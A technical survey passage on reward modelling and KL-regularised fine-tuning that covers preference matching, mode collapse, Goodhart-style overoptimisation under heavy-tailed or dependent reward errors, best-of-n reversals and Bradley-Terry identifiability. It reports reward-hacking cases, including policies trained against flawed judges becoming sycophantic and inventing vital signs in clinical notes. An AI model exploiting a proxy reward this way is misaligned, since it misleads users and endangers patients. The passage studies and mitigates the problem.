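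Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the responses' probabilities. The base policy usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, because a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially as the text gets longer.

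That explanation weakens the case that minority opinions are disappearing. One long text recommending tea may be far less likely than one short text recommending coffee, but there are far more long texts. How often a policy recommends tea depends on the total probability of all the texts that recommend it, which comparing two texts doesn't measure.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each response. The average of this bonus is the policy's entropy, so the objective becomes expected reward plus entropy, and its optimum is

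π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')),

with the sum over all possible responses. This is the exponential tilt of a uniform base policy at λ = 1. It is also the probability that a judge would choose y from the full set of responses, under the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to choices among many options. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching*. By solving a differential equation they prove that, among penalties and bonuses that depend on a response's own probability, only this one achieves it, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum.

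The guarantee holds only if the policy can represent any distribution, training reaches the global optimum, and the entropy bonus has a weight of exactly 1 relative to the fitted scores. The policy then matches the reward model, but it matches the judges only if the Bradley-Terry model describes them and the fit is accurate.

The method produced garbled text when applied directly to language models. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. OPT has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Each text gets a weight of exp(r), and the nonsense texts are so numerous that their combined weight far exceeds that of the sensible ones, even if their rewards are far lower. The KL penalty normally keeps nonsense rare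 because the base policy gives it almost no probability.

Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the entropy bonus to responses that are reasonably likely under the base policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They then measured how far the policy's odds between pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so the match was closer but still poor.

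### Whether a policy should match its judges

Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match the split in judges' preferences only for prompts that have no single correct answer. This restriction is necessary because if 30% of judges pick a false answer, a policy that matches them gives that answer 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit cannot distinguish differing tastes from mistakes, since either can produce the same 70/30 split.

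Even on questions of taste, a policy that matches the distribution of users' preferences can satisfy fewer users than one that always gives the most popular answer. Suppose that 70% of users want coffee, 30% want tea, and the policy can't tell which user it is serving. If it always recommends coffee, it satisfies 70% of them. If it recommends coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time, it satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching makes more sense when someone will use many outputs together, for instance to simulate a survey or collect ideas. Someone who only wants to know how opinion divides can ask for the percentages in a single answer.

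Preference matching also depends on how many ways each answer can be worded. Suppose coffee and tea have weights of 7 and 3. If we add a second wording of the tea answer that judges like exactly as much as the first, the weights become 7, 3 and 3, and the share of coffee falls from 70% to 54%, although nobody's taste has changed. The exponential tilt avoids this if the two wordings split the base probability that the single wording had before. In real text, some opinions can be worded in vastly more ways than others, so a policy that matches preferences between texts can badly misrepresent preferences between opinions.

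Matching therefore seems a reasonable goal for a limited class of prompts but a poor general standard. The exaggeration at high λ is still a loss wherever variety is valuable.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one a reward of 0. Some also drop the KL penalty. Without it, the objective is the expected share of correct answers. A policy that always returns the same correct answer has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that spreads its probability over a thousand correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that every distribution over correct answers is optimal.

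With the KL penalty, the objective has a unique optimum that doesn't collapse onto a single correct answer. The tilt multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(λ), so their proportions don't change. As λ grows, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to correct answers. If models trained this way lose variety among correct answers, the cause must be the training process or the limits of what the network can represent.

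Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an account of the training process. They consider a policy with one adjustable number per answer, which gradient ascent on the expected reward changes in very small steps. Without a KL penalty, the log-odds of answers i and j change at the rate

p_i (r_i − mean reward) − p_j (r_j − mean reward),

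where p_i is the current probability of answer i. The probabilities multiply the rewards, so of two equally good answers, the commoner one gains faster.

For example, a policy might start with two correct answers at 60% and 20% and one wrong answer at 20%. The mean reward is 0.8, so the reward for each correct answer is 0.2 above the mean. The first term is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the gap between the two correct answers widens. The last column below gives the exact solution for this case.

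| Share of correct answers | Two correct answers under the exact tilt | Two correct answers under gradient ascent, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 60% and 20% | 60% and 20% |
| 90% | 67.5% and 22.5% | 71.7% and 18.3% |
| 99% | 74.3% and 24.8% | 90.3% and 8.7% |
| 99.9% | 74.9% and 25.0% | 96.8% and 3.1% |

Most of the concentration happens late, when little accuracy is left to gain, so stopping early would preserve much of the variety. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with or without KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the original 3 to 1 ratio.

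One proposed fix divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which removes the advantage of being common. The policy then converges to probabilities proportional to rewards, so correct answers with equal rewards become equally likely. On a grid with four equally good peaks, a standard algorithm found only one peak, while the modified version found all four. The method requires a way to tell when two responses count as the same answer. It also needs nonnegative rewards with a meaningful zero, since adding a constant to every reward changes the proportions. Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero, so the method doesn't apply directly to learned preference rewards.

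An experiment with a real language model also suggests that the training process contributes to the narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, at a range of strengths, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base policy already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective itself, but under their own formula, equal rewards should preserve the base policy's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base policy almost never produced a 2, these runs collapsed further than the objective required.

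Dymetman attributes the narrowing to the policy's limited capacity. In his example, each text is three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens, and is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts are correct. He trained a policy that chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. The easiest way for it to produce a correct text is to repeat one token throughout. At λ = 5, 97% of its outputs were among the three texts made of a single repeated token, and at λ = 10, 97% were the same text.

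Dymetman notes that policies of the same limited kind can stay much closer to the base policy's distribution over correct answers. But the closest one by forward KL, a measure that penalises missing any correct answer, was correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base policy. A network this limited has to collapse onto fewer answers to become accurate. Large language models can represent far more, and nobody has shown how much this limitation matters for them.

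Capacity also helps explain a disagreement about the KL divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute lost diversity to the direction of the divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, KL(π‖target), which allows a policy to cover only part of the target. In response to the common belief that this direction favours narrow coverage, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a sufficiently flexible policy can closely match the target whichever direction it minimises. Both can be right, because the direction affects the optimum only when the policy can't represent the target. Even a policy that can represent the target may not reach it. When Dymetman let each token depend on both earlier ones, so that the policy could represent the target, gradient ascent with the KL penalty still collapsed at large λ.

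## Theory of reweighting by a reward that contains errors

A learned reward is partly wrong, and the exponential tilt favours a response that scores well by mistake as readily as one that deserves its score. Write the proxy reward as

r(y) = v(y) + ε(y),

where v is the true reward and ε is the error. Developers optimise r, and the question is what happens to the average of v.

One case has a very simple answer. Suppose that v and ε are independent over the base policy's outputs, and that each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The tilt then shifts the mean of each quantity by λ times its covariance with r. The variance of the proxy is 2, so its mean rises by 2λ. Its covariance with the true reward is 1, so the true reward rises by λ. The KL divergence from the base policy is λ², which gives

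gain in true reward = √KL.

Half of the apparent improvement is error, but the true reward never falls as the tilt gets stronger. Tilting by v alone would achieve the same gain in true reward at half the divergence, or a 41% larger gain at the same divergence.

### Independent errors use up divergence

Independent error causes no reversal even when the distributions aren't normal, as long as Z is finite. The tilt weights each output by exp(λr) = exp(λv) × exp(λε). If v and ε are independent under the base policy, the average of exp(λε) is the same at every level of true reward, so it cancels when we normalize. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as it would under a tilt by v alone, and the error only increases the divergence from the base policy.

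If v and ε are correlated but still jointly normal, the gain in true reward is ρ × (standard deviation of v) × √(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's outputs. The gain has the same sign as ρ at every λ, so a normal model cannot describe a proxy that helps at first and harms later.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the same normal model but optimise by keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.) When the true reward varies more than the error does, raising the threshold raises the true reward without limit, yet the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining outputs falls to zero. They call this case benign. The correlation falls because the threshold leaves little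 variation in the proxy. The correlation doesn't fall under the exponential tilt. A weak correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore poor evidence that optimisation has stopped raising the true reward.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent error can still use up so much divergence that almost none is left for the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are examples. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

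Their main theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any average proxy reward and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that average within that divergence. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of exceeding t to c/t for some constant c, and keeping relative probabilities unchanged on each side of t. The average rises by at least about c, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

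For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average and produces a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the tail is normal instead, adding c to the average requires a divergence of roughly ct/2, which rises with the threshold t. A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the base level as the divergence goes to zero, so the policy has an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement.

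These results don't require independence, but they show only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that training might not find them, and that the divergence and the true reward could both grow instead. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A small example supports this worry. Suppose the true reward is standard normal, and the proxy reward adds an undeserved bonus of 1,000 to one response in a million, independently of the true reward. At λ = 0.0138, the tilted policy returns a bonus response half of the time. The average proxy reward rises by about 500 and the divergence is 6.2 nats, but the average true reward rises by only 0.014. Tilting by the true reward alone would raise it by 3.5 for the same divergence.

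The paper's light-tailed theorem is more optimistic. If v and ε are independent and light-tailed, and v has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as λ does. This follows from the cancellation above, but it requires tails lighter than every exponential, a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light-tailed. With exponentially distributed errors, Z becomes infinite at a finite λ and the optimum no longer exists.

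To find out which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and, with Starling, 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed for attacking language models. A policy that returned the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, whereas the theorem for heavy-tailed errors describes a large gain for a small divergence. The tests found no sign of heavy tails, but they can't rule out rare extremes because they covered only two small models and the search was incomplete.

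One option for heavy-tailed rewards is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses Rényi divergences, a family related to KL. With such a penalty, the optimal policy weights responses by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

### Errors that depend on quality

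Experiments with a known true reward have nevertheless recorded reversals. If the errors in those experiments were light-tailed, independence must have failed, and this is the explanation that Kwa and colleagues favour. The covariance rule for the tilt shows what has to go wrong. The slope of the average true reward in λ is

Cov(v, r) = Var(v) + Cov(v, ε),

with everything taken under the current policy. The true reward falls exactly when bad responses have errors so much higher than good ones that the second term outweighs the first.

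The base policy's outputs may give no hint of this. Suppose that half of the responses are good, with v = 1, and half are bad, with v = 0. Errors are normal and average zero in both groups, but their variance is 1 among good responses and 2 among bad ones. Error and true reward are then uncorrelated under the base policy. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(λr) is exp(λ × mean + λ² × variance/2), so the odds of a good response under the tilt are

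exp(λ − λ²/2).

The share of good responses rises from 50% to 62% at λ = 1, returns to 50% at λ = 2, and falls to 2% at λ = 4. The difference in mean reward changes the log-odds of a good response in proportion to λ, while the difference in variance changes them in proportion to λ², so the variance dominates when λ is large. The share of good responses can therefore fall even if bad responses are not overrated on average, as long as they are harder to score.

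El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that equal variances don't remove the danger. They construct errors with mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but with the thickest tail at the lowest levels. Selecting more and more strongly on the proxy then drives the true reward towards minus infinity. A lighter tail isn't always safer, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors go with low true reward and follow a power law, and the true reward reaches its minimum faster when that power law has a lighter tail.

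Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that it is not enough for errors to average zero at every quality level if they are not independent of the true reward. The true reward is standard normal, and the errors are normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward approaches 0 as selection on the proxy reward becomes extreme. The limit should be 1, because responses with a true reward near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold than others in that range, and with normal errors they make up nearly all of the selected responses as the threshold rises. The example still makes its point, since the average true reward would have grown without limit with independent normal errors.

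A guarantee that survives dependence has to give up something else. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π0(y) (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)². Measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation there, assumed positive. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) √χ²].

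This holds for any form of dependence with that correlation, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength, which increases as the correlation weakens. But χ² grows very quickly, so in the opening example with independent normal errors, the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement at λ = 0.79, or 0.63 nats, although the true reward keeps rising at every larger λ. In benchmark environments prone to reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues found that policies trained with the χ² penalty often earned more true reward than those trained with a KL penalty.

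### The cost of tilting by the wrong reward

The tilt's own objective gives an exact measure of the damage. Put the true reward into J, let πv be the tilt by v, and let πr be the tilt by the proxy at the same λ. The earlier identity λJ(π) = log Z − KL(π‖πv) holds for every policy π, so applying it to both tilts and subtracting gives

J(πv) − J(πr) = (1/λ) KL(πr‖πv).

This difference is the *regret*. In the example with independent normal errors, it equals λ/2. Tuning raises the true reward by λ there, but the divergence penalty is also λ, so the tuned policy is exactly as good as the base policy under the true objective.

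The regret can also be written in terms of the error. Move gradually from the proxy to the true reward through rt = r − tε, with t going from 0 to 1. Expanding the KL divergence along this path gives

regret = λ ∫ (1 − t) Vart(ε) dt,

where Vart is the variance under the tilt by rt. The errors that count are those on the outputs of the tilted policies, especially those near πr. Developers usually measure errors on the outputs of the base policy, and these can be very different.

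In a simplified version of an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the base policy gives a bad response once in 1,000 queries. The bad response has a true reward of −1, but the proxy gives it +1. Every other response correctly gets 0. The mean squared error on the base policy's outputs is only 0.004, but at λ = 10 the tilted policy returns bad responses 96% of the time, and the regret is 1.6. If the bad response were a thousand times rarer, the mean squared error would be 0.000004, and λ = 16.9 would produce the same 96%. Each tenfold reduction in the mean squared error raises the λ needed to reach 96% by only 2.3.

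Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that, in general, the regret is at most the product of λ/2, the variance of the error on any chosen set of labelled outputs, and a *coverage factor*. This factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a policy on the path to its probability under the distribution that supplied the labels. With labels from the base policy, the factor in this example is 957 and the bound is 19. The bound is loose, but its large coverage factor correctly reflects the source of the problem, which is the distribution that supplied the labels.

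*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) works out how much more data a stronger tilt (larger λ) needs in one solvable model. Inputs are vectors with independent, normally distributed entries. The true reward depends on a single hidden combination of these entries through a polynomial with an upper limit. A two-layer network first learns the combination and then fits the reward from noisy scores rather than comparisons. In the bound on lost true reward, the part due to limited data shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the number of samples. If the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, this part also grows as λ^1.375, so keeping it constant while λ doubles would take about 45 times as many samples, even if coverage didn't worsen.

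That figure assumes the fit weights each sample by its observed reward. Weighting by an imperfect proxy, which is closer to practice, leads to higher powers of λ. These are upper bounds for an idealised model, so real losses may grow more slowly. Even so, the recommendation to choose λ according to how well the reward model has been fitted in the region the tilt will reach seems sound.

### Checking the top of the ranking

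Best-of-n has the same problem, but it is easier to measure there. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) plots the average true reward Q(u) of responses at each quantile u of the proxy reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by n u^(n−1). At n = 64, nearly half of that weight lies above the 99th percentile, so best-of-n can select poor responses even when the reward model ranks most responses well.

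They prove that the curve of true reward against n has no more turning points than Q has. If Q increases over its whole range, the true reward under best-of-n never starts to fall as n grows. A defect confined to the top share δ of responses changes the true reward under best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of the true reward, so it has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. If the true reward is bounded, the errors determine the value it approaches under best-of-n as n grows.

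| Distribution of the errors | Where the true reward of best-of-n ends up |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | Its maximum |
| Independent, Laplace with scale b (exponential tails) | The average under a tilt by the true reward at λ = 1/b |
| Independent, heavy-tailed (such as a power law) | The base policy's average |
| Normal, with a spread that depends on the true reward | The level of true reward where the spread is largest |

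The method that follows from this, *tail calibration*, takes a pool of responses with known outcomes, computes the average true reward of the top-scoring ones, and subtracts the average of the whole pool. A negative result is a warning that the top-scoring responses are worse than average. The method uses half of the data to choose a cap on n and the other half to test whether the cap helps.

Gui, Shao and colleagues applied it to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. Of the 65 combinations, six had a negative result, all in programming. One reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others lowered correctness from the start, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three is a Starling 7B model, apparently the same one whose rewards had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.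 This fits their view that dependence is the more likely cause of reversals.

Capping n gained about 9 points on the six bad combinations and less than 1 point on average over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as tail calibration did, so the main reason to use tail calibration is that it shows which values of n are risky. It requires labelled outcomes and can't certify any n larger than the pool. In the simulations, one heavy-tailed error distribution showed no reversal up to n = 512, although the theory guarantees one at some larger n. The results also don't apply directly to the exponential tilt, which depends on the gaps between scores as well.

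### Choosing which outputs to label

*Envelope sampling*, from Dandapanthula and colleagues, is meant for the exponential tilt. It uses a small budget of expert labels to correct a flawed judge before the final round of training. Labels on the base policy's outputs would mostly cover cases the judge already gets right, so the method chooses what to label by considering every reward function within a set distance of the judge. For each output, it takes the highest probability that a tilt by any of these rewards would give it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. The resulting labelling distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor.

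In practice, envelope sampling means optimising against the flawed judge first, then sampling from the resulting policy and giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. In a model where K equally likely bad outputs share a small total probability p, finding them all by labelling the base policy's outputs takes on the order of (K/p) log K labels. Envelope sampling takes on the order of K log K, and no method can do substantially better.

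One test used trivia questions on which a user had stated a wrong belief. The researchers restricted the model to the correct answer and the user's answer so that they could compute the tilt exactly. Tilting at λ = 4 by a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the base model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, whereas 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.

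The other test trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits. An AI judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
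| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base outputs | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope outputs | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was barely better than the untrained model's. The reference was GPT-5.6 Terra instead of a physician, and a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions, so the two may miss the same errors. The guarantee also assumes that training produces the exact tilt and that both the true reward and the corrected judge lie within the chosen distance of the original judge. The researchers acknowledge that the distance assumption is usually impossible to verify. If the original judge undervalues a kind of good response by more than that distance, the envelope may contain too few examples of it for the experts to notice.

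## When a Bradley-Terry fit recovers the preference ordering

A fitted reward can be accurate or inaccurate in its preference probabilities (how often judges prefer one response to another), its ordering (which response is better), and the sizes of its score gaps (how much better it is). Best-of-n needs only the ordering, while the exponential tilt also uses the gaps.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions about judges that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has one fixed true score. A judge perceives each score with some personal error and picks the response whose score seems higher. The difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution for every judge, prompt and pair of responses.

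All three targets require a single score per response, since otherwise there may be no ordering to recover. The logistic link matters mainly for the gaps between scores. If the errors are normal instead, the same account gives Thurstone's 1927 model, whose link is the normal distribution function. Raising the preference probability from 70% to 99% then multiplies the gap by 4.4, compared with 5.4 under the logistic link. A logistic fit that matched both probabilities would get the order right but overstate the large gap relative to the small one by 22%. The assumption that errors don't depend on the judge allows one set of scores to represent everybody, and it fails if, say, some judges consistently favour long answers.

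### Which preference probabilities have Bradley-Terry scores

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming true scores. Their data are triplets, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For a given prompt, let P(y, y') be the probability that a triplet has y as the chosen response and y' as the rejected one. The odds that y beats y' are then P(y, y') / P(y', y). They prove that the preference probabilities are representable, meaning that some Bradley-Terry scores reproduce them exactly, if and only if there is a positive function h with

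P(y, y') / P(y', y) = h(y) / h(y')

for every pair that occurs in the data. The proof is short. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds are exp(r(y) − r(y')), so h = exp(r) works. In the other direction, r = log h gives the scores.

It follows that odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds of A over C must be (7/3)² = 49/9, a preference probability of 84.5%. If they actually prefer A to C 75% of the time, no scores can reproduce all three probabilities, even though the judges' preferences don't look irrational and still satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. *To stay discovered* (2018), a paper on tournaments, defines this to mean that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half of the time, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two.

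A Bradley-Terry model can fit a leaderboard of average win rates perfectly without fitting the individual pairs, so the averages can't reveal the misfit. *To stay discovered* proves that if every pair of responses is compared, and no group of responses loses every comparison with the rest, any set of average win rates can be reproduced by some Bradley-Terry scores.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of generating data that guarantees representability. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution p+ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p−. The odds of y over y' are then p+(y) p−(y') / (p+(y') p−(y)), which has the required form, and the score is

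r(y) = log(p+(y) / p−(y)).

For example, a good generator might produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a bad one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2, so the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B, 5 to 1 that B beats C, and 15 to 1 that A beats C.

The converse is weaker. If preference probabilities are representable, then some dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses has the same probabilities, but the responses in the actual dataset need not be independent. The usual way of collecting comparisons breaks independence even when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If a judge chooses between two draws from the base policy, learning that the rejected response was excellent suggests that the chosen one was too. Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking the model with independence tests and treat strong violations as a warning sign.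 But ordinary preference data would fail such a test whether or not the Bradley-Terry model held, so a failure is weak evidence against the model.

Some datasets pair a rejected draft with a chosen response made by editing it. The dependence between the two can seriously distort the fit, because the triplets record what editors do to drafts and nobody has compared the two texts on equal terms. Suppose editors add detail to brief answers, add warmth to detailed ones, and trim warm ones until they are brief again. In the data, detailed beats brief, warm beats detailed, and brief beats warm. No scores can reproduce that cycle, even if every judge would rank the three answers in the same order. If editing runs in only one direction, the draft never wins, so the odds in favor of the edited version are infinite and no finite scores match them.

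### What the loss finds when no scores fit

Developers minimise the logistic loss whether or not the data are representable. To see what they get, consider one pair with preference probability p, to which the fitted scores assign probability q = σ(gap). The average loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = entropy of p + KL(p‖q),

where KL(p‖q) is the divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. The entropy doesn't depend on the scores. Summing over pairs gives the main theorem of Pukdee and colleagues on the fit:

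loss = constant + Σ w(y, y') KL(p‖q),

where w(y, y') is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, whichever response won. The fitted probabilities are therefore the closest that Bradley-Terry scores can come to the true ones, with closeness weighted by how often judges compared each pair. This is called a *KL projection*. If the true probabilities are representable and the model is flexible enough, the divergence can reach zero, and the fit recovers the probability for every pair that judges compare.

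When a Bradley-Terry model can't represent the true preference probabilities, whether the fit recovers the ordering depends on how often judges compare each pair. The table uses the example of A, B and C, with true preference probabilities of 70%, 70% and 75%, and varies only how often judges compare A with C.

| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted: A over B, and B over C | Fitted: A over C |
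|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| Equally many | 66.0% | 79.0% |
| Ten times as many | 63.8% | 75.6% |

The judges have the same preferences in every row, but the fitted rewards would differ even with unlimited data. Two teams could hire the same judges and get different rewards because they paired the responses differently. The order is correct in all three rows, but a Bradley-Terry fit does not always recover it.

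### Recovering the order under other links

Sun and colleagues argue that reward modelling doesn't require the right probabilities, because any increasing transformation of the true score ranks responses correctly. They replace the logistic link with the weaker assumption that the probability of a judge picking the better response lies between 50% and 100% and increases with the true gap in score. If this probability exceeds 50%, the true ordering agrees with more judgements, on average, than any ordering that gets a compared pair wrong. A method that maximised agreement would therefore order those pairs correctly, whatever the link.

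The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker than this argument. It depends on how often the model agrees with the noisy judgements, and it ensures better-than-chance results only when that rate is above about 98%. In one of the paper's examples, judges pick the better response in only 67.5% of pairs.

The logistic loss doesn't maximise agreement, but the projection theorem shows when it gets the order right anyway. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one response's score to zero gives

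Σ w(y, y') [σ(r(y) − r(y')) − p(y, y')] = 0,

with the sum over the other responses y'. Each response's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Now suppose that both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the base policy. All responses then face the same mix of opponents, and a higher fitted score always means a higher predicted win rate against that mix. The fit therefore ranks responses by their actual win rates against the base policy. If each response has one true score and the link is increasing, the better response does at least as well against every opponent, so the ranking is correct. The result requires unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score.

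A Bradley-Terry fit can get the order wrong when responses face different opponents. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and judges pick the better response 90% of the time, however large the gap in quality. They compare only A with B, A with D, and C with D. Under the logistic link, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, so the fit gives A and C scores of 2.2 and B and D scores of 0. These scores reproduce all three observed probabilities but put C well above B. Since A leads B by 2.2 and C leads D by 2.2, B could score as high as C only if A led D by at least 4.4, and the 90% preference for A over D implies a gap of only 2.2. Comparing B with C directly would correct the order only if those comparisons were more than about 16% as common as comparisons of each of the other three pairs.

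Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative that doesn't need pairs. They train an ordinary classifier to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones and use its log-odds as the score. When chosen and rejected responses are independent, the log-odds equal log(p+(y) / p−(y)), which is the Bradley-Terry score that Pukdee and colleagues derive. In the four-response example, though, the classifier makes the same mistake as the logistic fit, because it also raises C's score for beating a weak opponent.

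A more ambitious approach is to learn the link from the data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that some increasing function turns score gaps into preference probabilities, and fits that function along with the policy. With sufficiently varied comparisons, the data then determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt and one positive scale factor for all prompts. This is because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and the only increasing distortions of the gaps that preserve this addition at every size are rescalings. In principle, the relative sizes of the gaps can therefore be recovered without knowing the link. Because the data don't determine the scale factor, Kallus sets the strength of the tilt through a target divergence.

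### When the model cannot produce the right scores

A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't score each response independently. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish this problem from a wrong link function and from preferences that no score differences can explain. Their method uses a second, more flexible preference model to reduce the noise in the estimated reward. The method doesn't remove the loss in policy quality that remains with unlimited data, because the estimate still converges to the best fit within the wrong reward class.

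Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove the same projection result for direct preference optimisation, where the available scores are those that some policy can express. In their example, this limit on the scores reverses the order even with unlimited data from perfect Bradley-Terry judges. Three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the base policy gives them equal probability. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and for a weak tilt it can express only scores close to −θ for the best response, θ for the middle one and 0 for the worst.

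Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. The true reward gap between these two is 1, so the fit sets θ near 1. The best response then scores about −1, below the other two, and the trained policy earns less reward on average than the base policy. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, θ is near −0.43, which ranks the best response first but the middle one last. No value of θ produces the correct full order, and the mix of comparisons determines which mistake the policy makes. A two-stage method can avoid this failure if its separate reward model can represent the true rewards.

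Some models can order a pair correctly but only with a very small gap between the two scores. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show that a nearly minimal logistic loss then guarantees nothing about the ordering. If the gap can be at most 0.01, a correctly ordered pair has a loss of 0.688 and a reversed pair has a loss of 0.698. Training could easily stop before removing that difference. They restore a guarantee by requiring a minimum gap, or *margin*, which is smaller for responses with similar meanings. Their proof that the guarantee fails puts all the data on one small-gap pair, so it is a worst case. Small gaps are most natural between near-synonyms, where the wrong order would usually do little harm.

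### Margin and connectivity

With a finite number of comparisons, even a correct model gets some pairs wrong. Pukdee and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of test pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order. A pair is safe if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than its true gap, which they call its margin. For any threshold k, they bound the accuracy by

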